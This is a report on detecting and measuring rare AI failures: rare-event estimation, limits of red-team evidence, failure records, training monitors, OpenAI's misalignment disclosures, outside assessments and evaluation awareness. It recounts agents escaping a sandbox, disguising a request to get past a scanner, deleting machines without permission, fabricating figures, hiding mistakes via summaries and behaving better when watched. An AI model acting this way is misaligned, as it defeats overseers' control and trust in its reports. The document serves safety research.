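The team used its existing records of falls and crashes during training to train a small neural network to predict how likely an agent was to fail, given the starting situation and how far the agent's training had progressed. To find a failure in a finished humanoid agent, the team drew 10,000 starting poses and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with new draws until the agent fell. For the driving agent, they drew 1,000 track shapes at a time.

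They estimated the failure rate with importance sampling. They drew starting situations at random, ran the riskier ones more often, and weighted the results to correct for the extra runs. In theory, it is most efficient to test each situation in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two situations are equally common but one is four times as likely to fail, that one gets twice as many tests.

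| Attempts needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians for five agents. The last two give the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three. The team had measured the true rates separately, using 5 million random attempts for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. Finding a fall by the humanoid took 77 hours with random tests and about 76 minutes with the predictor, including the time to train the predictor.

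Uesato and colleagues also reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training. This usually found a fall sooner than random tests did, but for one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old poses caused a fall. An agent can learn to handle the situations in which it once failed and still fail in similar ones.

The predictor can also help developers choose between versions of a model. In random tests of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, 36 never fell, so the tests couldn't distinguish between them. The team used the predictor to choose a version at least three times as reliable. The latest version wasn't necessarily the best, because reliability rose and fell during training, as one might expect when rare failures barely affect the average reward.

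This approach depends on the earlier versions failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. They don't have to fail equally often, since a predictor that overstates every risk tenfold still picks out the same situations. But if the final agent has developed a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate it as safe, and the tests will seldom reach it. Most estimates will then be too low, with an occasional one far too high. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the targeted ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They argue that their predictor didn't miss important kinds of failure, since otherwise their estimates would have varied widely. They could check this against failure rates they had measured, which a developer with a new agent usually doesn't have.

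It is unclear how well the assumption holds for language models, because reward-based training can introduce failures as well as remove them. In OpenAI's experiments with o3, the model's tendency to side with its grader grew during training, so a predictor trained on earlier checkpoints might have underestimated it. The situations a language model faces are also harder to describe. Twelve numbers define a track in the driving simulator, whereas a coding agent's task includes instructions, files and tool results.

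### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

A language model may produce some outputs so rarely that no random sample of practical size would include them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate how likely such outputs are. They used language models with only one, two or four layers, which were small enough to run billions of times to find the true probabilities.

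The researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and each of eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and recorded which token the model ranked first each time. They selected 256 tokens that ranked first at rates between one in 100,000 inputs and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have produced an estimate of zero.

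Two of the methods used importance sampling. They calculated which changes to an input would make the target token more likely, tested inputs with those changes more often, and weighted the results to correct for this oversampling. One method treated each position in the text separately. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, so it could detect effects that depended on combinations of tokens.

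A third method recorded the model's internal activity just before the output for many random inputs, without searching for ones that produced the target token. It split each record into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample, then combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate of the target token's probability is the share of these that would lead to it.

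Both importance sampling methods beat the method based on recombined activity, which in turn beat a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to the model's scores. The bell curve method did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately worked better for the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk worked better for the larger ones.

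The researchers measured the error of an estimate q, when the true probability is p, as

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets 1.4, which makes sense if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. But the penalty is undefined for an estimate of zero, and several methods often gave zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer looking for an unknown failure wouldn't have those probabilities, so the methods would probably be less accurate in practice.

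The set-up was also much simpler than real use. The researchers drew each input token independently, always took the model's most likely output token, and defined the event as a single output token. A serious failure by an agent usually involves a long series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could judge longer outputs, for instance by answering whether code contains a bug, but they didn't test this.

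Another weakness of importance sampling is that it needs to find at least one input that triggers the event. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose input is practically impossible to work out from its output. Finding an input that gives one particular output would be practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. Wu and Hilton therefore think that methods based on a model's internal activity are worth developing, even though those methods did worse in these tests.

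*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports problems with both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and gives an estimate of zero. Methods that recombine internal activity tend to overestimate rare events, because two parts of that activity can be uncorrelated overall and still not be independent.

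The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose a tenth of inputs reach a first level on some measure of risk, a tenth of those reach a second level, and so on. After nine steps the probability is one in a billion, but the tester can estimate each step's probability from a few thousand inputs. The method requires a measure of risk that rises before the failure happens. Uesato and colleagues had ruled out similar methods for their agents because an attempt either failed or didn't, with nothing in between to measure.

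### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

A prompt that gets a safe response may get a harmful one on another attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to learn more from a test without failures. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts might both get safe responses if each is tried once, even if one would get a harmful response in 1 out of 100 attempts and the other in 1 out of a billion.

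The team, mostly from Anthropic, extrapolates from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n prompts reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that for large n it should often follow roughly

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where C and k come from fitting the curve to those ten prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have a probability of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. Making the number of prompts ten times as large has then reduced −log Q by a third, and the method assumes that it will keep doing so:

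| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 6.5% (forecast) |

Less dangerous prompts matter too when there are enough of them. If each of 500,000 prompts had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response would be 99.3%.

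Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the team used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling responses and judging them.

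The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In a separate result for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten. This is an advantage in a safety test, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

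In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the team sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts' average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would get such instructions in more than half of attempts. But the experiment took at least a million responses, and 100 responses to a prompt can't reliably measure a probability much below 1%.

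The method also worked for prompts that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the test had yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The 14-point error is more relevant to a developer whose tests have found nothing. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its actions as an agent.

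The forecasts assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same source. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption, and so do users who find new uses for it. Each forecast is based on only ten prompts, so a different sample could give quite a different result. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, whereas a popular model may receive billions of prompts. The method also wouldn't warn of a failure that only one exact phrase triggers if similar phrases don't raise its probability at all.

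### What red-team results can't prove

Even with a sound estimate of the failure rate, someone still has to decide how much it should change their view of the model. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model's harm rate is p and that it is only half as high. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

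Multiplying the earlier odds by Λ gives the new odds. Suppose someone considers a 1% harm rate and a 0.5% rate equally likely, and the model then passes 520 tests without a failure. Λ is 0.073, so they should now give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ would be 0.77 and the higher rate would still have a probability of about 44%. The number of clean tests needed grows quickly as harm gets rarer:

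| Higher of the two rates | Clean tests needed to cut its odds tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 |

Kaur turns this into an impossibility result. If a tester can run at most 100,000 independent tests, a clean result can't halve the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. That limit depends on the assumed test budget, and would be ten times lower with a million tests. DeepMind's automated red-teaming already generated 500,000 questions in 2022, though questions from a single model are unlikely to be independent.

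The result also applies only to tests in which the model fails at its ordinary rate. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agent fell about 0.9 times in 100,000 attempts, which is below Kaur's limit. By choosing where to test, the researchers could still estimate that rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 attempts. This is consistent with the theorem, and it shows that a better search can make estimates that are impossible with a larger random test. Kaur accepts that adaptive searches could move the limit, and thinks the most important open question about the result is how well they work for rare harms.

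Kaur finds that, when 520 prompts are used to test for a harm rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence of a lower rate than a single failure is. But a single failure also favours a lower rate. A tester would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so the likelihood ratio for 1% over 0.5% after one failure is 0.15. A single failure that others can reproduce still proves that the model is capable of the harmful output, and a clean result cannot rule out that capability.

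The strength of the evidence from a red-team campaign depends on how much more often the campaign would succeed against an unsafe model than against a safe one. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against a safe model 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Both campaigns succeed equally often against unsafe models, so their success rate against those models alone can't show which one gives stronger evidence.

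This reasoning requires a developer to run the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate of their red-teaming against them. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the responses to earlier ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines more generally when attack success rates count as measurements of safety. According to Kaur, it concludes that the conditions for comparing systems are rarely met.

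If a safe model and an unsafe one would produce the same test results, the likelihood ratio is 1 and more tests of the same kind don't help tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this is true of hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model without one. They accept that behavioural tests can establish narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain capability or that its bias stays within stated bounds.

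Seth and Sankarapu are concerned that governments increasingly ask for evidence that dangerous properties are absent from AI models. They reviewed 21 laws, frameworks and recommendations, and compared the model access needed to support each document's claims with the access outside testers normally get. The two did not fully match in any of their seven main examples. The ratings depend partly on the researchers' judgement, and they checked only 4 of the 21 documents against the original text.

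Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as probes that read its internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside testers rarely have the access this requires, and a developer could train a model to avoid being flagged by the probe without making it safer. They therefore suggest a voluntary trial that combines probes with two other kinds of internal evidence. They say they would revise their position if, among other things, behavioural tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release.

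Their argument applies fully only to a model that never reveals its hidden objective. If each test had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the objective, 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. But the test results may well not be independent. A model that recognises the test setting and behaves well throughout would pass all 3,000 tests for the same reason, so together they might provide little more evidence than a single test.

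## What should be recorded while a model is trained and used?

Developers usually track a training run with a reward curve, which plots average reward against the number of training steps. The curve shows whether the policy is getting better at earning reward but not how it fails, and two checkpoints with the same average can fail in quite different ways. To see how their failures differ, developers have to save individual failures with the conditions that produced them and compare checkpoints on more than reward. A training run produces far more rollouts than people can read, so other models do most of the searching, and they miss some failures. Outsiders see only what developers publish or let them examine.

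### Two checkpoints with the same reward

Suppose two checkpoints of the coding agent each pass the tests on 800 of 1,000 tasks, so both have an average reward of 0.8. When the earlier one fails, it nearly always tells the user that the bug is still there. The later one falsely claims to have fixed the bug in 150 of its 200 failures. The reward curve is flat between them, although the later checkpoint is much worse to work with.

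Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured a difference of this kind in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* Their main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target and a program can check the answer exactly. The team first fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on examples that included admissions of failure, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only task success and leaving out the penalty for drift. They measured failure disclosure, the share of completed but failed attempts in which the model admits that it failed.

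The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems and admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. If two models with the lowest and highest admission rates each solved 420 of 1,000 problems, the first would fail to admit 431 of its 580 failures and the second 56.

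Tiny differences in computation were enough to produce the variation. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues changed only how the processors divided up each batch, which changes the rounding but not the mathematics. Across six such set-ups, disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another experiment, they restored a run at its halfway point and continued it ten times with different random sampling. Across eight such tests, the standard deviation of the final disclosure rates was typically about 10 percentage points, but in the most extreme test the rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

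Average disclosure of failures was 67.7% before reinforcement learning and 62.8% after it, but it rose in ten runs and fell in the other ten, so the models hadn't simply learned to hide failures. More likely, the reward left this behaviour largely unconstrained, much as the reward in CoinRun left agents free to ignore the coin. A control experiment with the phrase "Thanks for the question" supports this explanation. The phrase's frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90% when nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, but when a marker in the prompt did, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

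The contrast is clearest in small models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, disclosure still varied a great deal, but the solve rate varied more than it had in the small models. The same was true of a 32-billion-parameter model that the team asked, rather than fine-tuned, to report failures. Training with PPO, another method, gave a smaller spread in disclosure. Penalising drift only on failed, properly formatted answers also reduced the spread, but the small models then solved fewer problems.

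When a model doesn't report a failure, developers can conclude little about whether it succeeded. Some undisclosed failures ended without comment, but in the 7-billion-parameter runs, models falsely claimed success in 2% to 59% of failures. Developers therefore need to check outcomes independently and measure disclosure at each checkpoint they might release.

Anthropic already tests several checkpoints for dangerous capabilities. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that some checkpoints did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. The company included the scores from all of them in its final capabilities report so that it wouldn't miss an ability that was weak in one checkpoint but stronger in another.

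### One failure, field by field

A useful failure record lets someone who wasn't there reproduce the failure, judge it again and find out whether it has gone away. The following record for the coding agent is invented:

| Field | What it should contain | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Training run and step | Run 12, step 4,000 |
| Environment | Task, starting files, tools and permissions | Fix a date bug in a folder that also holds the user's notes, which have no backup; no internet access |
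| Full rollout | Every message, action and tool result | 38 steps; at step 31, a clean-up command deletes the notes |
| Reward given | The score and how the program or grader reached it | 1, because all 24 tests passed |
| Judge's verdict | Kind of failure, and which judge decided | Unauthorised deletion and a misleading report ("no other files changed"); flagged by a model judge, confirmed by an engineer |
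| Severity | Harm done, and harm likely in real use | None here, because the notes were a copy; permanent loss of work in real use |
| Trigger | The condition thought to cause the failure | Files without a backup in a folder that the agent tidies before testing |
| Recurrence | Results of repeated attempts, with and without the trigger | 7 of 50 attempts with such files, 0 of 50 without |
| Action taken | Changes made, and when to test again | New test added; reward now 0 if unrelated files change; retest at step 5,000 |

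A rollout's reward and the judge's verdict on it are most useful when recorded together. If a rollout earned a reward of 1 but the judge counts it as a serious failure, that points to a blind spot in the reward, and a developer can search for all such disagreements at once. The verdict alone would not show whether training had been discouraging the behaviour or reinforcing it.

The trigger is a guess until someone tests it, so the recurrence field includes attempts without it. If the notes had no effect, a split as uneven as 7 to 0 would occur in only about one in 80 experiments. Describing the trigger well can also help people find related failures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes an agent that had permission to delete three remote machines but couldn't find them. It picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. "Can't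 find the thing it has permission to delete" is a better description of this trigger than "deletes machines" because it suggests further tests with files, databases and user accounts.

The full rollout takes up the most storage, but a summary can't replace it. A later judge may notice something the first one missed, such as the false statement that no other files had changed, but only if the original text still exists. Developers should also record the environment, because they can't fairly repeat the test on a new checkpoint if the files or permissions have changed.

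### Searching the rollouts of a training run

Reading a random sample of rollouts is the simplest way to find failures worth recording, and it also gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are. But a sample small enough to read will probably miss rare failures. Developers are more likely to catch these if they sample separately from each checkpoint and type of task, and read more of the rollouts that look odd, such as those that earned full reward in unusually few steps.

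A language model can write a short summary of every rollout so that the review covers more of them. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, and uses the lists to group the summaries into clusters. A reviewer might find one cluster about failed installations and another about agents that edited the tests, without having thought to look for either. But a rare failure can go unnoticed in a large cluster of ordinary rollouts, and clustering can't reveal an action, such as a deletion, that the summary left out.

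Summaries by AI models leave things out, so reviewers need to check a sample of them against the original rollouts, including some from clusters that look harmless. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

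Users' reactions also provide clues once a model is in use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose unknown failures from the way users respond. For example, a complaint that a file has vanished can reveal a failure nobody had written a test for. This method depends on the user noticing the problem, so it would probably work less well when the model gives a convincing false report.

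Developers also run monitors, which are model judges that read rollouts and flag suspected misbehaviour. In its December 2026 account, OpenAI says it tracks these flags across reinforcement learning steps to spot new behaviours and the return of old ones. It uses the results to help investigate what in the training caused a behaviour and decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

A rise in flags doesn't necessarily mean that training has made the model worse. Suppose a monitor flags 3 of 10,000 rollouts at one checkpoint and 12 of 10,000 at a later one. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time, so a team that tracks 50 kinds of flag could easily see one or two such changes by chance. Harder tasks or an update to the monitor could also cause the rise. A developer who has kept the full rollouts can rule out the monitor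 update by running the same version of the monitor on both sets.

OpenAI has released a few figures of this kind. When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Some of these summaries contained instructions to conceal mistakes or other misbehaviour. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra. This drop of about seven-eighths is a large improvement if the monitor was equally good at recognising both models' behaviour. If Astra's instructions were subtler, part of the drop could be due to the monitor missing more of them.

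OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company's cards for GPT-6.2 describe fixed tests for several kinds of failure, including getting around restrictions, hiding obstacles from the user, exceeding permissions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Agents can commit many of these failures while completing their task. A developer could also use the categories to label failure records, then compare the number of cases found in training with the results of the corresponding test.

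OpenAI continues to monitor a model when its employees use it. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it applied the instruction to them too. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its researchers' work differs from other people's. It adds that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company can learn less about how the model would otherwise have behaved.

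People may notice a failure and still not act on it. OpenAI has acknowledged that as early as late May 2026 an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and that some early signals should have prompted action before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Each record should therefore describe the failure accurately and state who is responsible for responding and by when.

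### A long-running model and the failures its tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how records from internal use can change both tests and safeguards. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model soon misbehaved in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its isolated environment should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the environment and submitted the results. Earlier models had given up at that point.

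In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the part the scanner had recognised. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately wasn't enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

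OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole rollout so far and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Users also got a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, on 20 July, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

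The case is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it recreated or what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught. It had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so doing well on them doesn't show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. One miss it rated as low severity was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out. The command would look more serious in a record that separates actual harm from potential harm.

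### What OpenAI reports to the public

Before September 2026, OpenAI often held back cases of misalignment until it had several to publish together or a new model's system card to put them in. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports, set up a regular process for disclosing them. The company defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour that doesn't fit the model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*).

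Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how to handle it. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer and have no fixed deadline. If the teams decide against publishing a case, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders.

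OpenAI's incident reports cover what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the incident, among other things (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). A failure record needs these fields and others. OpenAI can publish a report before it knows the cause or has a remedy, which should get information out sooner but leaves some accounts unfinished.

Several of the first six reports concern agents that did something improper to complete a task. One agent had correctly identified a list of large lakes but couldn't cite a source, so it uploaded its own data to a public website to cite. Another looked for earnings figures using an access key that someone had accidentally exposed online. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for.

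A third report describes models in training that used an internal software repository to exchange notes between rollouts that should have been separate, and used those notes to improve their answers. Mediafax reports that OpenAI is concerned this undermines the assumption that training and test samples are independent. The formulas for estimating failure rates rely on the same assumption.

The reports also show how long a failure can go unnoticed. On 18 July, an unreleased model related to Astra used its working summaries to instruct its continuation to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI eventually found 27 such summaries and saw no obvious way the behaviour would have increased the reward. It discovered the problem on 9 August, 22 days later, and published it 38 days after that. The new targets could shorten the time between discovery and publication, but they don't help developers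 discover failures sooner.

OpenAI says the six reports shouldn't be taken as a measure of how often misalignment occurs. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that they also don't reflect the full range or severity of cases the framework covers. Earlier that month, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that the company knew but didn't disclose it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

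Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting systems on seven points, including who submits and receives reports, how reporting is enforced, and whether the system covers events that could have caused harm but didn't. OpenAI's framework covers such events fairly well, since several of its first reports describe failures without known victims. Its main weakness is enforcement, because the framework is voluntary and the company that trained the model also decides which cases to publish. A fall in reports could mean that the models had improved, the monitors were missing more, or the company had become more selective.

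### What outside assessors may examine

Outside access could help to distinguish between these explanations. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the assessment, they may see checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in more detail:

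| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that tests and monitors missed | Covers one run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to |
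| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, in order to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assessment comes closest to an independent check of the training records. METR can sample checkpoints, training rollouts and the monitors' records from the run, and decide for itself what to look for. If it finds serious failures that the monitors didn't flag, it can start to estimate how much the monitors miss. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A single run also can't show whether the same training would produce the same failures again, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it might not.

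Apollo also has access to training data, flagged behaviour and records of how OpenAI intervened during training. A team of six will spend four months on questions such as whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Transluce has about six weeks for its first assessment, with a longer one planned for early 2027.

Critics say this falls well short of an employee's access. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who isn't on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that interviews matter because employees can tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors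 can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

The rules on publication are better than in some earlier work, at least for Apollo. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could test the final model and a version without some of the usual safeguards, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm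 something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

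## Do tests predict behaviour in real use?

Tests before release are useful only if a model behaves in much the same way with real users. It may not, either because the test differs from real use in an important way or because the model recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour. OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real work, and all six did worse in the test. Researchers have mostly worried about the opposite, that models will look safer in tests than they are. Replaying real conversations with a new model avoids some of these problems and has predicted many failure rates fairly well, though it badly underestimated one.

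### Two gaps between tests and real use

A test may predict a model's behaviour badly even when the model believes the task is real. *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a developer who tests a model for cybersecurity work by having it design and build a company's security systems, then uses it for a different kind of cybersecurity work. Similarly, OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that tests meant for shorter tasks had missed.

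Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave differently in a test than in real use, even when the two closely resemble each other. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the usual fear that a model will recognise a safety test and appear more cooperative than it is, or hide a dangerous ability. The model would then fail more often in real use than in the test.

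Some experiments suggest that models behave differently when they believe they are being tested or watched. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of the evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas along with a rule that conflicted with some value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when the prompt said that someone might monitor their answers. According to Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, the difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. But these prompts told the models whether anyone was watching, whereas in most safety tests a model has to work out for itself that it is being tested and what the test rewards.

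### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents it scored 0.95, close to the human score of 0.996. All the models mistook too many real conversations for tests.

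Asking a model whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test when someone raises the possibility, but not whether it would think of it unprompted. The question itself also made some models suspicious. Researchers therefore also use a second model to search the tested model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) applied both methods to GPT-5.2. It also measured metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work when that isn't part of the scenario. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is being tested, and it can be wrong about what the grader wants.

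| Source of GPT-5.2's transcripts | Detector called it a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning included metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the finished transcript. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called solution.py. On the reward-hacking tests, the detector recognised every transcript as a test, but the tested model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. A tester who checked only the model's reasoning would think the tests were far more convincing than they were.

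Written reasoning can also be hard to interpret. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI reports that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it. The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this, and a search for "test" would have missed it.

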